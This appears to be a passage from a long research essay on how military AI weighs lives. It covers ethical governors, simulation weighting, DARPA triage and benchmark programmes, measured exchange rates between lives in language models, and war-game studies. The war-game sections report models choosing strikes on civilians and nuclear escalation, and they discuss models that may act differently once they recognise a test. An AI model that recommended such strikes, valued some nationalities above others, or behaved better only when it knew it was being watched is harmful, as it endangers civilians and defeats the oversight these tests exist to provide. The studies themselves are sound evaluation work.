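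All of this depends on the drone identifying objects correctly. The governor receives a label for each object, such as "combatant", with a measure of certainty, and the drone may attack only if the certainty is above a threshold set before the mission. If it is too low, the drone could manoeuvre for a better view. Arkin and his co-authors called it a major assumption that machines could tell targets apart accurately in war, although they thought this would eventually be possible. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the case studies gave the program this information in advance. The tests therefore show that the rules produce the intended result when the facts are right, but not how a drone would perform if it had to establish the facts itself.

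The governor would fail if the recognition software made a confident mistake. If the software labels a man carrying an oxygen tank as a fighter with a rocket, the rules that protect civilians never apply to him. If it makes this mistake more often with one ethnic group, the drone will kill more of that group's civilians even though the governor is impartial between labels. To find the problem, a tester would have to swap the people in front of the camera, because swapping the labels in the database would not reveal it.

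Dennis and Fisher credit the governor with an ability to justify its decisions, since it can show the operator which constraint blocked an attack. However, it is mostly reactive. It can choose another weapon or request a new plan from the planning software, but it can't itself suggest waiting until the taxi has left. These accounts give no sign that the Pentagon adopted it. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and hear little or nothing about whether anyone will use it, though he was somewhat encouraged that the Pentagon kept talking to him. A later version watches conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers and intervenes when, for example, somebody raises their voice.

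### Weights from simulations

The governor compares a few release points for one attack, but a headquarters may want software to simulate thousands of plans. No commander could decide how to weigh the harms in each one. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, therefore propose that people approve a way of scoring each ethical attribute, such as the proportionality of an attack, before the simulations run. The software would then weight the attributes without help, based on how much their scores vary, and the commander would choose from a short list of plans.

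They reason that an attribute which hardly varies cannot help anyone choose between plans. If every plan costs about the same, for example, they can ignore cost. More precisely, they look at how much an attribute varies when the software runs one plan in many situations, and whether it varies more for some plans than for others.

For attribute *r*, let *v*ᵢ(*r*) be the variance of its scores across the simulated situations for option *i*. Their first method turns these variances into shares,

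*p*ᵢ(*r*) = *v*ᵢ(*r*) / Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*r*).

It then calculates the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal,

*E*(*r*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*r*) log *p*ᵢ(*r*),

and gives each attribute its share of the total entropy as a weight,

*w*(*r*) = *E*(*r*) / Σₛ *E*(*s*).

In the worked case, an autonomous weapon on patrol detects a column of enemy armour, with no known civilians nearby. The software has to rank two scenarios by how favourable it is to use the weapon in them, based on two attributes, force protection and proportionality. Protecting the troops is more prominent in scenario 1, and scenario 2 is more ethically complex. Akay and his co-authors drew 1,200 scores from a probability distribution instead of running a real simulation. Force protection averaged 15 in scenario 1 and 8 in scenario 2, with variances of 7 and 2.5. Proportionality averaged 4 and 10, with variances of 1 and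 4.

For force protection, the shares of variance are 7/9.5 and 2.5/9.5, or about 0.74 and 0.26, and their entropy is 0.576. For proportionality, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the entropy is 0.500. The weight on force protection is therefore 0.576/1.076, or about 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for proportionality. Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94, and scenario 2 scores 8.92.

The other two methods use the same data. One compares the shares of variance with a human expert's forecast and gives more weight to the attribute on which the two differ more. The other compares each attribute's entropy with that of the remaining attributes.

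| Method | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference from expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Comparison between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.50** | 9.00 |

If *w* is the weight on force protection, scenario 1 comes out ahead when

15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*),

which requires *w* to be above 6/13, or about 0.46. Two of the methods put the weight just above that point and one puts it far below. The choice of method therefore decides the ranking, and a commander who saw only the ranking would not know that a statistician had made a moral choice for him.

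None of the methods has a convincing justification for its weights. Akay and his co-authors argue that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar for every option, but their entropy formula gives it more weight, because entropy is highest in that case. For example, if the variance of proportionality were 4 in both scenarios, their argument implies that proportionality should lose weight. The formula would raise its weight from 0.46 to about 0.55, which is enough to put scenario 2 first.

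The method that uses an expert produces an even stranger result. It gives proportionality 93 per cent of the weight because the expert's forecast for it was less accurate. The expert forecast shares of 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection, close to the simulated 0.74 and 0.26, but 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality, against a simulated 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert had forecast proportionality perfectly, its weight would have been zero. The weights in the last row of the table would be equal whatever happened in the simulations, because with only two attributes the published formula gives each of them the sum of the two entropies minus one.

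Akay and his co-authors apply their reasoning to deaths as well. They write that if casualties are high in every military scenario, and so vary little, casualties should have less weight. This is partly right, because a commander whose every plan would kill 40 people can't use the death toll to choose between them. But he doesn't need to lower its weight, since subtracting the same penalty from every plan leaves the ranking unchanged, however large the penalty is. The lower weight matters only once somebody finds a plan that would kill 30, and then it gives that plan less credit for saving ten people. High casualties in every plan are a reason to look harder for a less deadly one, or to call off the operation.

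Low variance can also hide a large difference between plans. Suppose plan A kills 40 civilians in every simulated situation and plan B kills five. Both variances are zero, yet the difference in deaths is probably what the commander most needs to know. The entropy formula could not assign a weight here because it would have to divide zero by zero. Even in ordinary cases, the formula doesn't do what the remark about casualties describes. It uses only each option's share of the variance, so an attribute would get the same weight if all its variances were a hundred times smaller.

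These weights also change with the list of options. If staff add a third plan to the simulation, the shares and entropies change, and the first two plans may swap places even though neither has changed. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out because its weights are fixed. A government could not publish such weights in advance, since it would not know them until the simulations had run.

Akay and his co-authors acknowledge that variability is not the same as moral importance. They answer that the decision-maker has already expressed importance by approving the range of scores for each attribute. The scoring scale therefore sets the real weight on lives. If a commander lets force protection range up to 20 and proportionality only up to 10, he has favoured his troops before the software calculates anything. He would have trouble working out by how much, because the scores are not numbers of lives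 and so don't give a value for *k*. Akay and his co-authors also conclude that human judgement remains important. A commander who chooses the final plan can reject a bad one, but he can't choose a plan that the weights removed from the short list. They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could derive its own weights in the same way before deciding whether to fire, in which case no commander would make the final choice.

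### Triage tuned to an expert

Designers can also base the weights on how human experts choose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment for decisions that have no agreed right answer and leave no time for discussion. According to Defense Daily's *DARPA Selects Performers For Trustworthy ‘In The Moment’ Algorithms*, the programme began with triage in small units and was to move on to mass casualties. The researchers measure how a particular expert makes difficult choices, then set the software to choose as that expert would.

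In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes on which experts differ. "Merit focus" is how much someone prioritizes patients based on the patients' moral responsibility for the situation. "Affiliation focus" is how much someone prioritizes patients with closer ties to their own military unit. "Personal safety" is how much the medic prioritizes their own safety during triage, and "search or stay" is whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have. Affiliation focus directly measures partiality, and the software can raise or lower it.

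The method behind this uses language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions and recommend decisions. Several of the same researchers had already published a test set for it in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024). Cognitive scientists wrote its 62 triage scenarios, which cover six attributes, including utilitarianism and fairness. Someone low in fairness might favour friends, members of their own group or people of high status. Each scenario offers choices labelled as high or low in an attribute, and a model scores a point if it picks the choice that matches its target.

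To reach a target, Hu and colleagues defined the attribute in the model's instructions and told the model to be high or low in it. They then added a vote across several answers. For a target of high fairness, they collected five answers under high-fairness instructions and five under low-fairness instructions, then scored each choice by subtracting its low-fairness votes from its high-fairness votes. Suppose the model picks Ann over Bob in three of the five high-fairness answers and in all five low-fairness answers. Ann scores 3 − 5 = −2 and Bob scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the software treats Bob first, although a simple majority of the high-fairness answers would have chosen Ann. The subtraction removes some of the model's general preference for a choice and leaves the effect of the instructions.

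It worked well with some models. When given no target, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 matched high targets 49 per cent of the time and low targets 51 per cent. Instructions raised these figures to 80 and 76 per cent, and the vote raised them to 83 and 86 per cent. But accuracy on high targets fell from 61 to 47 per cent with another model, Falcon. All of these models are now obsolete.

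*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such methods and gives an example of how a target can change a model's decision. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The untuned model selects the thief for treatment first. When the target is high "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, the model selects the other patient first because he has more "moral merit". The rule that only medical grounds may determine priority would forbid this in a field hospital.

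Across the six attributes, instructions alone raised the average accuracy of four language models from about 50 per cent to between 66 and 75 per cent. Kaleido, a model that scores how relevant a value is to each choice, did better, and its larger version reached 83 per cent. But Kaleido did no better than chance on fairness. The original collection has only six scenarios about fairness, each used with a high and a low target, so one answer changes the fairness score by more than eight percentage points.

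*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found frequent labelling errors in the original set, corrected them and enlarged the set to 200 cases. It also found that models followed high targets much more readily than low ones. With plain instructions, GPT-4o matched 88 per cent of the high targets and 22 per cent of the low ones. The paper's method makes the model list the relevant facts about each patient, weight each fact for the target in question, drop the facts with very small weights and add up the rest for each choice. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on low targets to 68 per cent. The low targets include some, such as low risk aversion, that have nothing to do with favouritism, so at most part of the model's original failure to match them was a healthy refusal to favour some patients over others. If there was such a refusal, the new method removed much of it.

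McVay and colleagues tested the idea on military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants answered triage questions that measured their attributes, then rated how much they trusted AI systems after seeing their decisions. The systems matched the participant closely, matched them poorly or had no target to match.

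Participants trusted a system slightly more when its decisions matched their own more closely. The correlation was 0.22 when a system matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so the match accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks much larger. When participants had to hand decisions over to either a matched system or one with no target, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. A small but consistent preference can produce that figure, because a forced choice does not record how strong the preference is. McVay and colleagues also report that people's measured attributes predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in a virtual-reality emergency, so the questions seem to measure more than what people say about themselves.

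The designers intend the software to match an expert's partiality. They start from the fact that competent medics disagree, and that a medic who has to hand over patients to the software in a crisis will want to know it would do what she would have done. Software that isn't matched to a particular expert also has tendencies, but nobody chose them. Measuring affiliation focus at least makes a medic's favouritism visible. If a hospital commander learned that a setting gave the home unit extra priority, he or she could object to it, which is difficult when the preference exists only in a medic's head.

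But trust is poor evidence that the partiality is acceptable. A medic who wrongly puts her comrades first will naturally trust a machine that does the same. The study's participants were people who make triage decisions, not wounded soldiers from other units, who have the most to lose from a high affiliation focus. Software matched to one of the medics in Luban's figures who would treat a comrade first could repeat that choice wherever the army installed it, even long after that medic had left.

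Whether matching is a fault should depend on the attribute. The law lets medics decide whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have, and reasonable experts will differ about how much danger to accept, so on those matters it makes sense to copy the person who would otherwise decide. But Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention gives medics no discretion to favor patients by unit. The researchers could keep measuring affiliation focus to train medics, but fix it at zero in any software that ranks patients.

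Fixing it might lead some medics to refuse to delegate to a system that did not share their loyalty. The 85 per cent figure suggests that matching matters to them, but the system they did not choose was a model with no target. Nobody asked them to choose between a system that shared their loyalties and one that openly followed medical need, so the experiment can't show how many would have objected to the second.

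### Testing obedience and ethics

Another DARPA programme leaves the weights to whoever builds the weapon and tries to test the result. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to develop benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act ethically in it. The benchmarks were modelled on "technology readiness levels", a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a machine is.

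The programme was to last two years. By the end of the first, a benchmark was supposed to cover 80 per cent of the situations it was designed for and to return the correct level in 68 per cent of trials. Both targets rose to 95 per cent for the second year. "Correct" here means only that minor variations of a situation get the same score, so a benchmark could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In DARPA's example, 50 versions of a situation differ in details such as whether the weapon uses infrared or radar, and if 30 of them get the same score, repeatability is 60 per cent.

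DARPA wanted the tests to reflect "military operational values", the principles that guide soldiers during operations. It called adherence to the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants an operation to achieve, a key part of the work. DARPA also required adherence to the law of war and the rules of engagement, so a weapon could not score well by obeying an unlawful order. But within the law, commanders differ greatly in how much danger they will accept to spare civilians. If one commander would accept three civilian deaths to save one of his soldiers and another would accept only one, a weapon that followed their intent would use a *k* of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Both versions could score well for following intent, even though they give the same lives different weights.

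An officer can answer for a weapon that does what he meant, and a weapon that replaced his moral weights with its own without his knowledge would be hard to control. But if obedience counts toward a weapon's ethics score, the public cannot tell from a high score whether the weapon protected civilians or carried out the wishes of a commander who cared little about them. DARPA planned for an outside group to advise on ethical, legal and social questions, and its members could ask for separate scores for obedience and ethics.

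DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and his co-authors work. The university's American partner on its contract is Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that nobody knew whether the goal was possible, and called the work "wildly aspirational".

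In May 2026, Diller, Barnes and colleagues, several of them from Kitware, published *REBAR*, a benchmark with DARPA funding. *REBAR* scores weapons against the five principles DARPA had listed and uses the same idea of readiness levels. It breaks the principles into 43 testable attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone identified a particular vehicle.

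Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that had to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar, with civilians at various distances. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The result is useful because the drone would have passed a test that measured only mission success. However, the trial covered only one simple search program in simulation, so it shows that the benchmark can detect an obvious failure, but not whether it could distinguish a good system from a slightly better one.

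"Ethical difficulty" in REBAR often means difficulty in seeing. The example for recognising vehicles rates a situation by rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. On the benchmark's five-point scale of "ethical tension", finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it among clutter in the rain is a 5. A table like this would rate deciding on a clear day whether a launcher is worth six civilian lives as easier than finding a truck in fog, although the moral question is much harder. In its call, however, DARPA said the aim was to learn how weapons reason about ethical problems, not how well they detect objects, and it gave enemy deception and orders that create dilemmas as examples of difficulty. The fault is in REBAR's examples and could be corrected, because users can write their own tables and can give the drone perfect information to separate errors of reasoning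 from errors of vision.

A drone's REBAR score can rise when it fails a check, so the score should be read together with its confidence figure. Suppose a drone faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, its score is the lowest difficulty, 30, with a confidence of 100 per cent. If it fails the easiest check, REBAR leaves that check out, so the score rises to 50 and confidence falls to 67 per cent. An officer who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that failed. Diller and colleagues report both numbers for this reason, and low confidence exposed the drone's behaviour near bystanders.

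Confidence is a count of passed checks in which every check counts equally, and this is another hidden weight. In the example, a missed vehicle and an endangered family would each lower it by a third. When a single figure covers dozens of checks, a failure to protect civilians could barely lower the score if the software succeeds at finding trucks. Diller and colleagues avoided this by publishing the results for bystanders separately.

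### The "equitable" principle

The closest thing to impartiality in these tests is the Pentagon's "equitable" principle, which is to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in AI. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, recommended it in 2019 as one of five principles for military AI, along with responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon set out the five again in a 2022 strategy. In its call, DARPA's example of meeting the principle is that developers took such steps while developing, testing and deploying a system.

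This principle is much weaker than impartiality because it covers only unintended bias. It applies if a recognition program wrongly labels men from one tribe as fighters more often than other men, but it does not forbid a general from ordering programmers to count each of his soldiers as 2.5 civilians, since that bias is intended. It also covers only what developers do, and they could take every reasonable step and still produce a program that endangers one group more than another.

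Diller and colleagues still listed "equitable" among the five foundations of their score in May 2026. Researchers working with DARPA money were therefore still using the principle, but their use of it in a benchmark does not show whether the Pentagon holds its own programmes to it. Even if the Pentagon applied it fully, it would not determine how to weigh an American soldier against a foreign civilian.

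REBAR can already generate thousands of versions of a scene with different weather and numbers of bystanders, so a more demanding test would take little extra work. Its users could rerun a scene with the bystanders' clothing, language or apparent nationality swapped, and count how often the drone's decision changed. They could also replace the bystanders with civilians from the drone's own side, the comparison Margalit and Walzer wanted soldiers to make.

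## Do language models weigh lives equally?

The researchers who tuned language models for triage chose how far each model should favour some patients over others. A headquarters could also ask a general-purpose model which of two plans is better, without tuning it first. Any weights the model gave to different lives would then come from its training, so a tester would have to offer it many choices and infer the weights from its answers.

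### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 models. Each question described two states of the world and asked which one the model preferred, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders, since position can affect the answer, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

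They then fitted a statistical model that treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50 per cent, and a wider gap between the means gives a more reliable choice.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve

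*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same utility, and the ratio of their sizes is the exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. American lives also ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. An American headquarters that used GPT-4o might therefore have had a tool biased against its own citizens. Asking it about this would have been little help, because, as Mazeika and colleagues note, the same model may deny any such preference when someone asks directly.

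A mild preference can produce an extreme ratio if the model barely responds to the number of people. Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope, *a*. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life if the curves are *a* × ln 10, or 2.3*a*, apart. With *a* at 1 and the two variances adding up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time. With *a* at 0.2, it would do so only 68 per cent of the time, yet the exchange rate would still be ten. Such a weak response to numbers would also be a serious fault in a planning tool, because the tool would rate a plan that saved ten times as many lives only slightly higher.

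The shape of the curve also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to value a gamble at roughly the average utility of its outcomes. If that holds for lives, a model with this curve would value saving ten people for certain the same as an even chance of saving one person or a hundred, even though the gamble saves about 50 people on average. A model could have identical curves for every country, and so pass the swap test, and still give up about 40 expected lives to avoid a risk.

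Some of the differences between countries may also have a more innocent explanation. The model was asked which state of the world it preferred, and it might associate a life in Pakistan with greater poverty and so with greater need. A swap test shows partiality only if the tester holds such circumstances fixed, and changing the name of the country implies changes in many of them.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options contained a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. If preferences about lives carry over to open questions in the same way, they could affect the plans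 a model recommends.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, describes a later, informal replication that compared lives by race and sex. Only one of the models tested, Grok 4 Fast from Elon Musk's company xAI, weighed lives roughly equally. The replication's author believed this was deliberate because it matched Musk's own views. If that guess about the company's intentions is right, a developer can train a model to weigh lives more equally. The post also points to several critics of the original method.

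### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held under translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text. In June 2026, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, a team mostly from Cambridge, argued in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these checks were too easy. In practice, a model usually makes choices while doing some task, so the team asked models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the answers with those the models gave when asked the question alone. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

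The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 outcomes, which included deaths averted, sums of money and a nuclear war. Each model chose between every pair of outcomes 20 times in each of five contexts, for a total of 122,500 choices. A separate experiment asked the models to compare countries, for example by which has the cooler people.

The 50 outcomes kept broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Human life, which covered an averted death and an added year of life in each of seven world regions, was among the least stable categories. Its average correlation was 0.88, and the correlation between the two contexts that differed most was 0.71.

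Even these lower figures may overstate how stable the order of regions was. A model that always ranked an averted death above an added year of life, but ordered the regions at random each time, would still have an average correlation of about 0.75. Qwen3's correlation fell to 0.42 between its two most different contexts, so a ranking of regions from one would be a poor guide to the ranking in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two contexts.

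The exchange rates varied more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude it was 3.68 times, the largest of the five models, even though Claude's ranking of lives was the most stable. The rate at which models exchanged money for a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

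These results seriously weaken the claim that a model has one fixed exchange rate between lives, but they do not show that models weigh lives equally. If a ratio of ten shrank by a factor of 2.47, it would still be about four. This comparison is rough, because the 2.47 covers every kind of outcome and comes from ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues counted how many people in one country the model treated as equal to one person in another. Trhlik and colleagues also did not retest GPT-4o.

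The bare question produced rankings that differed more from the others than those of any context except the Reddit post. In the experiment on countries, all five models leaned further towards rich countries when they answered the bare question than they did on average, and further towards poorer ones when they wrote a video script. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a change of task alters a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. An army would have the same problem in either case, and the study does not show which way the weights would move at a headquarters, because nobody asked a model to draft an operation order.

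### Equal concern and willingness to harm

A model can give everyone equal weight without being willing to sacrifice one person for several others. Psychologists separate the two attitudes with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five measure "impartial beneficence", or commitment to the good of everyone regardless of distance or personal ties. The other four measure "instrumental harm", the willingness to hurt someone for a greater good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) lists the statements. An example from the first group is that people should care equally about all human beings on the planet, and one from the second is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

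In humans, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm are largely independent. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) reports that people with more empathic concern tend to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Someone who wanted military software to respect Nagel's absolute limits would want the same combination of equal concern for civilians on both sides and refusal to kill any of them as a means to an end.

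*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the scale for language models by correcting for known biases in how they answer questionnaires and adding enough statements to make it ten times as long. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses the same division to study models that discuss moral dilemmas in groups. Separate scores are useful because a single score for "utilitarian" answers could rise either when a model gives more weight to strangers' welfare or when it more readily endorses killing them. But the scale measures agreement with general statements, so a model could endorse equal concern for everyone and still choose one Japanese life over several American ones.

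### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

War simulations let researchers observe whom a model attacks when it has a side to fight for. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 30 simulations of an air war with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. One model played all six nations for 14 turns, and none had a real country's name. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list had 15 actions that were not strikes, five attacks on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

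| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one sixth | 14.77 |

All three models mostly avoided civilian targets. Nations that picked actions at random would have attacked such targets about 42 times in a simulation of up to 252 actions. But any strike on a hospital would break the rule of distinction, so none of the models was safe to follow without checking. Only Llama and Gemini differed from each other by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes.

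Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three historical attacks. The figures run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that recommended moderate strikes on the first day of a war might therefore recommend deadlier ones later, and a single-question test would miss the change.

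Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. There were only ten simulations for each model and region, so the test could have missed even a fairly large bias in attacks on civilians.

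### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

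At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of the games it played, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

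GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 was a cautious adviser. Only some scenarios had deadlines, though, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The models also differed in how they treated civilians. When GPT-5.2 escalated, it limited the strikes to military targets and avoided population centres in its written reasoning. In one game, Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's population centres. These examples show differences in willingness to harm, but no model had to choose between its own citizens and the enemy's, so the game doesn't show how the models weigh their lives against each other.

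Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used real countries. Their test has 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which state was seeking advice and asked models to choose a recommendation from a fixed list. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

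In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these recommended only threats. No model recommended using the weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did. The models looked far more restrained here than in Payne's games, but those games give two rivals many turns to provoke each other, while each of these questions stands alone.

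The advice depended heavily on which state was asking. Averaged over all eight models, the rates were:

| State receiving the advice | Nuclear threat or use recommended |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% |
| Russia | 16.9% |
| France | 16.8% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% |
| China | 12.3% |
| India | 11.2% |
| Israel | 11.2% |
| United States | 9.6% |

GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and about 13 per cent for the United States. Claude's ranged from 7 per cent for Israel to 16 per cent for Pakistan.

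Jensen and colleagues warn against calling these differences bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model's advice may reflect Pakistan's actual strategy. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Equal rates would not have shown impartiality either, because a model could give every state the same advice and still always favour the citizens of the state it was advising.

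### What simulated crises can show

These studies show that a model can recommend an unlawful strike or a nuclear attack under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a real headquarters, because the rates depend on choices the researchers made. Half of the actions available in Drinkall's study were strikes, which he admits may have encouraged aggression. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line when it escalated. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's nuclear rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. The same sentences raised the rates of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4 points and had no significant effect on the other five models.

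Repeating a question can change the answer too. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to an identical question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent. A commander who asked only once would not know whether the model would answer differently if asked again. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

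A fixed list of options may keep models from giving better advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. But Payne's games offered many ways to back down, and the models made none of the available concessions, so a short list cannot explain all of the aggression.

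Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Payne's invented states and Drinkall's nameless nations are obviously artificial, and in one of Payne's games Claude's reasoning referred to what "the scenario explicitly states". A model trained to appear safe might behave better in a test than it would in real use, while another might launch missiles because no real people would die. None of the three military studies measured how recognising a test affects the results, so nobody can correct the reported rates for it.

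The studies also lack a human baseline. Jensen and colleagues left one out because experts disagree so much that a baseline would have required answers from a wide range of people. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is concerning, but those models are now old. Ordinary people are not a reassuring standard either, since many Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey preferred the nuclear option. Without officers playing the same games, a rate of 95 per cent cannot show that models are more dangerous than the people they would advise.

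Most of the models are also out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and Meta has superseded all the Llama models tested. Google has replaced Gemini 2.5, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro with later models, including the Gemini 4 family that Willison (2026) describes. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast also have successors. The exact rates therefore describe older models, though armed forces may keep using a model long after the public has stopped. Drinkall notes that GPT-4o was cleared for classified work in January 2025 and that Scale AI built a planning tool on Llama 3. Newer models will not necessarily be more consistent. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, the smallest model was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most.

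A fielded system adds instructions, classified documents and further training to the model, and any of these could change how it weighs lives. Officers then review the model's output. The published tests can't replace a test of that whole system, but an army could use their methods to run one.

### Who changed places

The five main studies swapped different things, and only two both swapped the people whose lives were at stake and asked the model to choose between them.

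| Study | What the researchers exchanged | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Country of the people affected | Exchange rates between lives |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Region of the people affected, and the task | Changes in rankings and exchange rates |
| Drinkall | Region of the war | Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets |
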